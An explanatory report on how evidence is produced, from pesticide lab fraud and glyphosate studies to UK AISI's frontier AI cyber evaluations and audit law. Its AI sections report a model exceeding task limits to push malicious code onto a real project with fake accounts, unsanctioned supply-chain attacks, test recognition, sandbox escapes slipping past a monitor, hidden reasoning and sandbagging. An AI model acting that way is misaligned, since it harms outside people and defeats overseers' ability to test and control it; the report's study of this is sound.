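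Guidelines don't help if the laboratory makes up its results. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the US. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of the work private laboratories did in the country. A former assistant testified that wild rats got in and chewed the feet of the caged ones, and that a manager invented body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. In 1975 IBT sent its largest customer, Monsanto, a draft report that called one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did.

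FDA staff noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies in 1976. According to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, the agency found similar problems at other laboratories. Its rules on good laboratory practice took effect in June 1979. The EPA followed with its own rules in November 1983, weeks after a court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of fraud. In its announcement, EPA (1983) acknowledged that it had registered some pesticides on the basis of IBT's data and that many of them then needed lengthy retesting.

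Under these rules, a laboratory writes a protocol before the study starts and names a director responsible for the whole study. It keeps the raw data and tissue samples, and a separate quality assurance unit checks the work. An inspector should be able to trace any number in the final report back to the original record. These requirements make it much harder to fabricate data, but they do not make an insensitive test more sensitive. A company can still argue over the wording of a conclusion, although a reviewer who has the raw data can count the tumours independently.

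The rules also depend on checks by the EPA, which inspects laboratories and audits their data, as its *Good Laboratory Practices Standards Compliance Monitoring Program* describes. *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the inspection programme needed improvement. After approval, pesticide makers must also report new evidence of harm to the EPA, a duty that tobacco and oil companies did not have when they concealed their own research.

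### No data, no market

Industrial chemicals were harder to regulate because tens of thousands were on sale before anyone required tests. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA generally had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to a lot of it, before it could order a test. Without tests, the agency often could not make that finding. Over three decades it required testing for only about 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when its reviews began. In 2016 Congress gave the EPA broader power to order tests.

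Article 5 of REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, is titled "No data, no market". A company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data before it makes or imports a tonne or more of it per year. More data is required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies that sell the same substance must share animal studies, and they need the agency's permission before they run the more demanding ones. REACH is about as purely evidence-seeking as any rule, since the basic duty depends only on tonnage.

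The agency does not certify registered substances as safe, however, and it thoroughly checks only a fraction of the files. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three quarters of the 286 files it checked. It chooses many of these files because it suspects a gap, so the overall figure is probably lower. Still, many companies had entered the market with incomplete data.

### Which glyphosate studies the EPA and IARC used

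Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, is the most widely used pesticide in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In September 2016 the EPA concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at relevant doses. Regulators in the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan agree with the EPA.

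IARC relied on limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence of two ways in which glyphosate could cause cancer, one of which was genotoxicity, or damage to DNA. In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) counted the genotoxicity tests that each agency had used and concluded that the agencies differed most sharply on genotoxicity. Benbrook was a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto, which is a reason to look at the counts before the conclusions. The counts cover tests of pure glyphosate, commercial weedkillers that contain it, and the main substance it breaks down into.

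| Type of test | Company tests with a positive result | Published tests with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Micronuclei (fragments of chromosomes) in live mammals | 1 of 29 | 10 of 20 |
| Chromosome damage in live mammals | 0 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Direct DNA damage | 0 of 2 | 59 of 68 |
| Other | 0 of 8 | 11 of 17 |
| All | 1 of 95 | 89 of 122 |

The two groups of scientists mostly ran different tests, so the totals, 1% against 73%, are less damning for the companies than they look. More than half the company tests used bacteria, in which glyphosate hardly ever has an effect. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient, and Benbrook suspects that companies ran so many because they are a cheap way to add negative results. Some of the repetition arose because several companies sell glyphosate and each had to support its own products.

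If each type of company test had produced positive results as often as its published counterpart, about 33 of the 95 company tests would have been positive. The choice of tests therefore accounts for roughly half the gap. Differences in the substance and dose tested probably explain some of the rest. Company authors sometimes observed an effect but classed the result as negative because the dose was excessive or had simply poisoned the cells. Academic researchers may also have left negative results unpublished. Benbrook's counts cannot separate these explanations from bias in the laboratories.

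The agencies then gave the tests different weight. IARC used mostly peer-reviewed studies and did not consider roughly a hundred company tests that the EPA relied on. The EPA cited only 51 of IARC's 118 core tests, and gave little weight to 24 of those because they involved commercial products, which also contain chemicals that help glyphosate penetrate a plant. In one experiment on human blood cells, a commercial product with such additives damaged DNA at one-fiftieth of the concentration at which pure glyphosate did.

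### Different questions about glyphosate

Much of the disagreement arises because the agencies asked different questions. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer under any conditions, while the EPA assesses risk, meaning whether it is likely to do so at people's actual exposures. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objects that IARC counts any evidence of possible carcinogenicity, however irrelevant to real exposure. Benbrook replies in effect that some people's real exposure is high, such as a farmworker whose leaking backpack sprayer soaks their clothes for hours, and that the EPA's 2016 cancer evaluation concentrated on residues in food. The EPA's 2017 risk assessment did cover farmworkers and found no risks of concern, according to the agency's *Glyphosate* page.

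Benbrook concedes that IARC would probably not have classified glyphosate as it did if it had limited itself in the same way as the EPA. According to FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*, an editorial in the journal that published Benbrook's article called both kinds of exposure relevant. That seems right, so a good part of the dispute was never about whether company studies were honest. But the EPA still had to justify its own answer, and in June 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that its conclusion on cancer lacked substantial evidence, partly because the agency had departed from its own guidelines for assessing cancer risk. The EPA withdrew its decision that September, though it maintains that the underlying finding may still be correct.

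The companies' influence on published research was also a problem. In November 2025 a journal retracted a widely cited review from 2000 that had found Roundup safe, over concerns that Monsanto employees had helped write it without acknowledgement. The EPA responded that it does not base assessments on review articles. Lawsuits had made Monsanto's internal emails public, and Kabat uses documents from the same lawsuits to criticise how IARC reached its finding.

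There may be fewer such documents in future. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that people cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA has approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The Court thought companies' reporting duties, the EPA's monitoring and citizens' petitions were enough to bring new evidence to the agency. Whether a label carries a cancer warning now depends more on how the EPA interprets the studies.

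The EPA is now reviewing these studies again for a new risk assessment of glyphosate. It had planned to finish in late 2026, but *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reported in September that the assessment was due in early 2027. In November, scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a federal research institute, released three reviews of existing studies before peer review. They found a "positive association" between glyphosate products and blood cancers, according to *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026). They also wrote that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out", a passage that *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) quotes in arguing against them.

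Both sides claimed more than the reviews support. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, presents the reviews as refuting the EPA, while Health Nerd thinks they basically agree with it. The institute's summary concludes that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. This is a weaker finding of risk than IARC's "probably" but a stronger one than the EPA's "not likely".

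### How the EU opened the studies to outsiders

In Europe the argument was mainly about secrecy, because EU regulators had used company studies that outside scientists could not read in full. In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition asking the EU to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The Commission rejected both requests, arguing that companies, not taxpayers, should pay for the evidence, but it promised more transparency. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled two decisions by the European Food Safety Authority to withhold glyphosate studies.

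Under Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, companies remain in charge of the studies but must notify the food safety authority of each one they commission to support an application, including the laboratory and the planned dates. The regulation covers pesticides, genetically modified crops, food additives and other products in the food chain. The laboratory must also notify the authority of the study, so the authority can compare the two lists. If the company later leaves out a study it had notified, or submits one it had not, the application is invalid unless the company has a good reason. Correcting the omission adds a six-month delay.

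These duties deal directly with a company that runs four studies and submits the best one. They do less about a single poorly designed study, which the regulation addresses through other provisions. When a company seeks to renew an approval, the authority consults the public on the studies it plans to run. The authority also publishes the studies in each application, except for limited confidential details such as manufacturing methods. If results conflict or a serious controversy arises, the Commission can ask the authority to commission publicly funded studies to verify the evidence.

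### How sponsorship affects results

The best-known measurement of the effect of company funding comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Each paper typically covers many studies. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues wrote the review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It appeared in 2017, and a journal version followed in 2018.

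Cochrane Primary Care's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that company-sponsored studies found favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 1.4. If half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would. Favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common in company-sponsored studies. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results, which suggests that some of the bias is in how results are written up. There were too few papers to tell whether findings on side effects differed. Nineteen papers compared the size of the benefit, but their results varied and could not be combined.

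Lundh and colleagues found no sign that the company studies were technically worse. Those studies did about as well as others on random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding. The review attributes the difference in results to an industry bias that standard checklists miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a placebo or a low dose of a rival and still run the trial flawlessly.

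The Cochrane figure of 1.27 reflects more than bias, because companies and public funders test different things. A company normally drops weak drugs before paying for a large trial, so more of its trials should succeed even without bias. In a 2024 article, the economist Tamar Oostrom addressed this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. A drug appeared 36% more effective when its manufacturer had funded the trial. Trial design and patient selection explained little of the gap, which shrank as advance registration became common. Oostrom's result is stronger evidence of bias than the Cochrane figure, and the shrinking gap is the best evidence that registration helps. Neither result necessarily applies to pesticides, where regulators prescribe more of the method.

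### The case for company studies

Company studies have advantages over academic ones. They are often larger, they follow standard methods that make results comparable, and they come with records that a regulator can check, which published research often lacks. In August 2026, the EPA asked the public for glyphosate studies it might have missed, along with the underlying data or directions for obtaining them, so that it could judge each study's quality (EPA 2026).

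A regulator that receives all of a company's studies can also be better informed than someone who reads every journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The companies had registered 74 trials with the agency, and FDA reviewers considered 38 of them positive. All but one of those 38 were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA reviewers' count only 51% had. The same companies had paid for nearly all the trials in both counts, so the gap came from which results they chose to publish. This is also a reason to be wary of IARC's preference for published studies.

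Full data help less when nobody has required the relevant test. The long-term animal studies that companies submitted on glyphosate tested the pure chemical, although farmers spray mixtures. The Ramazzini Institute, an independent Italian laboratory, eventually ran a two-year rat study that included commercial products, and reported more tumours of several kinds in 2025. According to Food Safety Magazine, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee reviewed the study in September 2026 and decided that it did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

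## Tests by government institutes

The British government hired its own testers for frontier AI, whereas drug and pesticide regulators mostly check tests that companies have run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has evaluated models since November 2023. Its staff do not answer to any developer, but they can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them.

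### Access by agreement

AISI has no legal right to see a model and relies on companies' consent, whereas the EU's AI Office can now compel access. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for AISI, states that the institute is not a regulator. As of August 2026, Britain had still not announced mandatory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

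In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute the early access to their models that they had agreed to at the Bletchley Park summit. It wanted the government to name any developers that had refused.

Cooperation later grew closer. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, which included deep access to the companies' systems, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI often receives versions of their models without the safeguards that customers face. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes: informing governments about risks and helping the companies strengthen their systems. The second purpose gives companies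 a reason to cooperate, because skilled testers find their weak points before criminals do. It also creates a mild conflict of interest, since an evaluator who helps repair a safeguard may later have to report on how strong it is.

For its first two years, AISI shared results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes much more, though sometimes without naming the model. Neither AISI nor the developers appear to have published the agreements that govern these tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer sees drafts or may ask for cuts. AISI and developers sometimes coordinate. In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the same incident on the same day, and each referred to the other's.

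Developers that give AISI access to their models do not necessarily control its findings. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) OpenAI probably did not welcome that finding. But a company that disliked such reports could stop providing access to its models, and AISI could do little about it.

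### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its first public overview, combines two years of tests on more than 30 models in areas that include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The 2025 models completed about half of the cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level, up from under a tenth two years earlier.

The report also covers safeguards, which AISI's staff test by looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a range of dangerous requests it should refuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time this took rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The figure compares two models, so it does not mean that safeguards across the industry became 40 times stronger. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.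 Needing several hours of an expert's time is a real obstacle for a casual user but would do little to stop a determined group.

For a lawmaker, the main advantage of AISI's report over system cards is that one team applied similar tests to many companies' models. A developer can change its tests from one model to the next, which makes its scores hard to compare over time. The report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", and readers must decide how much danger a given score implies.

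### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release is a warning, but it also advertises the model. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments wanted independent verification. AISI had early access and could compare the model with older ones on tests it had been developing since 2023.

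AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model must take over through a long chain of steps. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. On a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers and did not reach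 the industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore more useful to a security officer at a small company than to a minister worried about power stations.

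A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. The results are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

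With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

The change of version also matters for tests before release. If Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) matched the versions correctly, AISI's April findings described a weaker model than the one Glasswing's members received. A law that requires such tests would have to specify which version the evaluator gets and what happens when the developer improves it afterwards.

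### How fast the abilities grow

AISI also estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold.

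Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could no longer measure by how much. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, far below the 100 million it allows on the ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The limit keeps models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do.

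The direction of the trend is well supported, since METR's separate tests on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The exact rate is less certain, and AISI warns against treating the curve as a forecast.

### Epoch AI's review of the Mythos claims

Anthropic had claimed "a leap" in finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared that claim with the public evidence. It combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Because most of the tests measure exploitation, Epoch AI accepted that part of Anthropic's claim.

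Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, though the model raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but this rise may partly reflect the scale of the search. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, but that software had already been heavily checked, including with several AI tools.

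| | Exploiting weaknesses | Finding weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A leap | A leap |
| AISI | A step up over earlier models | Part of the same tests, with no separate score |
| Epoch AI | About seven months ahead of trend | Size of the practical gain unclear |

The three assessments agree on exploitation, but they are not independent. Epoch AI's index includes AISI results that Epoch AI read off published charts, along with figures from Anthropic and from OpenAI's system cards. Epoch AI had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps. AISI's test is the most valuable of the three for a legislator because the developer did not run it. Epoch AI split a broad claim into two parts and noticed that money could explain one of them.

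### The July 2026 incident

AISI's testing went wrong in July 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 another capture-the-flag challenge. The network was simulated, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the task that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

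AISI published a report on its own failure on 4 August and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. The failure suggests that a government tester can cause some of the harm it was set up to measure. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time, and could resume most of its work.

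The incident also led AISI and Anthropic to investigate the same behaviour. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation at AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

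Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. The answer matters commercially as well as scientifically, because only improved training would be good news for customers. Repeating the same test could not settle the disagreement, since newer models would attack less often during tests under either explanation.

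### Why test recognition weakens the evidence

An evaluation is useful because it predicts what a model will do elsewhere. If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave well during the test and differently in use. Drug trials deal with a related problem by blinding, but nobody has a reliable way to blind a capable model. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

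AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs when it does not suspect a test. If it never suspected one, it would have about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 test runs without an incident, so a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. If it recognised tests and misbehaved in only 0.1% of them, it would have about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the evaluator could not tell it from a safe model by that result.

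A government institute and a developer that use recognisable tests will both get results that are too favourable, because the distortion comes from the model, whoever runs the test. Their agreement may then give lawmakers false confidence. A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time, while a model that fails may have held back. In 2025 AISI tried ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance, and the most dependable way to recover a model's full ability was to train it further on correct answers. An evaluator can do that only if the developer permits it or the model's weights are open.

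Bad behaviour is harder to interpret. A developer can argue that the model attacked because it thought the targets were imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. This is sensible because the model had poor reasons to think the targets were imaginary, and a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous anyway.

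Anthropic also measured test awareness in Mythos 5.2, by inspecting the model's internal activity. It judged that awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). This is compatible with AISI's figure, because a model can show test awareness without acting on it. However, cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate to correct the other results.

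### Whether monitoring can make up for it

If tests before release are less reliable, developers have to depend more on monitoring models in use. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have nothing to read in such cases.

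In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused that often in the weakest sandbox too, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI tested a version without safeguards, and the result is better evidence of what the model can do when told to than of what it would do unprompted.

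The developers reported similar findings here. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI acknowledged the same about GPT-6 Astra. Neither company gains much from saying so, which makes the agreement more persuasive than it was for the Mythos cyber claims.

### Criticism of the evidence for scheming

AISI's researchers have also criticised evidence of danger for being too weak. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues examined studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They compared these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found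 that much of the apparent conversation was imitation of the trainers.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on scheming. Some studies reported a few dramatic transcripts, lacked a proper control condition, or used words such as "pretend", which imply the intention under investigation. Much of the work came from a small community of people already worried about AI, who might be inclined to over-interpret the results. Summerfield and colleagues wanted researchers to state a hypothesis in advance and to compare the model's behaviour with what it does when it has no reason to scheme. They did not argue that scheming is impossible.

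The criticism remains useful, but it applies less well to the strongest work since. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their test in controlled variations and compared several companies' models, and the original attack happened outside any simulation. Even so, that attack is weak evidence of scheming in the strict sense, because Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, though it ignored the limits on how to pursue that goal. Describing Mythos 5 to a legislator as an AI with secret aims of its own would misrepresent the kind of danger AISI had found.

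### Influence on British policy

AISI's findings have had their clearest effects outside legislation. Developers use them to repair safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber security. After its Mythos Preview results, AISI advised companies to take practical steps such as installing security updates promptly.

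Decisions by ministers or Parliament that depended on a test result are much harder to find. In 2024 the Commons committee was concerned with whether AISI could get access to models at all, not with its findings. In September 2026 another parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, Business Quarter reported in December. AISI's cyber tests show how quickly models are gaining abilities, but they did not measure self-improvement, so they support Burnham's warning only indirectly. Test scores also could not settle whether a national law or an international agreement should come first.

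AISI has not asked for legal powers over developers. In a speech on 22 September the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers help with this but states that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements". This position probably helps AISI keep developers' trust.

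### The US centre and the international network

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also tests models by agreement. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The American centre has paid particular attention to Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The model is open-weight, so the centre didn't need DeepSeek's consent and was fully independent of the company. But the centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so its findings may favour American models. Joint testing gives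 some protection against national bias. In July 2026 the British and American institutes together found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul and continued working on common evaluation practices. AISI published an account in July 2026 with both "best practice" and "open questions" in its title. The network's guidance does not bind its members or the developers.

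Institutes need some agreement on method because a test's settings can change its result. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing a model may use changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found cheating, which can inflate a score, in all of its cyber evaluations. Two institutes that set different limits or treat cheating differently could therefore send their governments accurate but conflicting reports on the same model.

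## Evaluations and audits by outside organisations

Government institutes depend on developers for access to models, but taxpayers pay their staff. A private external evaluator may depend on the developer for access, income and permission to publish. The best-known private evaluator is METR, the nonprofit whose policy director answered technical questions at the SB 1047 hearing. Others include Apollo Research, SecureBio and Transluce.

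Outside organisations carry out both evaluations and audits, which people often confuse. An evaluation estimates what a model can do or how dangerous it is, while an audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own policy requires. An audit result doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, since a company can pass by following a weak policy and can fail for skipping a test on a harmless model. California's bills dealt mainly with audits, and the EU's Code of Practice deals mainly with evaluations.

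### What "independent" can mean

Developers, evaluators and legislators all want outside reviewers to be independent, but independence can refer to several relationships, and an evaluator can be independent in only some of them.

Ownership is the easiest tie to check, because an evaluator is not independent of a developer that partly owns it or helps to govern it. Personal ties are harder to judge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. The comparison is strict, since accounting has a far larger pool of qualified people, but the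 accounting standard is close to what most legislators mean by "independent auditor" in a bill.

An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates can still be independent, because financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit. It matters more whether the fee depends on the finding and how much of the evaluator's income comes from one client. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

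Control over publication can range from a veto over the whole report to a right to remove a few trade secrets. An evaluator may be free to reach its own conclusions but unable to disclose the evidence for them.

Most evaluators rely on the developer to give them access again the next year. This can distort the evidence even if no evaluator changes a finding to please the company. Suppose a developer works with ten evaluators, and its safety reports deserve criticism every year. Five evaluators are strict, each with a 60% chance of publishing criticism in a given year, and five are lenient, each with a 20% chance. If the developer drops any evaluator that criticises it, then after two years it will on average still be working with about three of the lenient evaluators and fewer than one of the strict ones.

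### California's audit clauses

SB 1047 at first gave the state a minor role in auditing. A proposed Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors through an "optional" process, and developers could have certified for themselves that a model was exempt from most of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed both provisions in June 2024. It removed the exemption and added a requirement that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a large model, which would have allowed an auditor to delay a release.

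The version that the Legislature passed in August brought the duty forward by two years but weakened it. Developers would have had to hire an auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material and publish a redacted copy of the report. A state agency would have written binding rules on auditing, including on auditors' independence. But this version dropped the Frontier Model Division and the certificate that a developer would have needed before release.

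| Bill and version | Audit duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before the June 2024 amendments | None; optional accreditation of auditors | – |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | January 2028 |
| SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | Yearly audit of compliance, with a redacted public report | January 2026 |
| SB 53, before the late amendments | Independent audits | 2030 |
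| SB 53, as signed | None | – |

SB 53 has no audit requirement because legislators removed it late in the 2025 session. Who insisted on the removal is less clear. Senator Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed SB 1047, and industry groups opposed the new bill too, so there was pressure to drop its more expensive requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor". Amodei had an obvious interest in saying so, and did not say in that passage who was. The signed law requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

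There is also a reasonable argument that mandatory audits would come too early. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. On this view, outsiders should spend their time producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own opinions and judge which evaluators are competent.

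This is a good argument against asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against audits of compliance. An auditor doesn't need to determine how dangerous a model is to check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its safety framework. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Without audits, the attorney general will mostly have to learn of violations from whistleblowers, incidents or the companies themselves.

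### When the EU Code requires an outside evaluator

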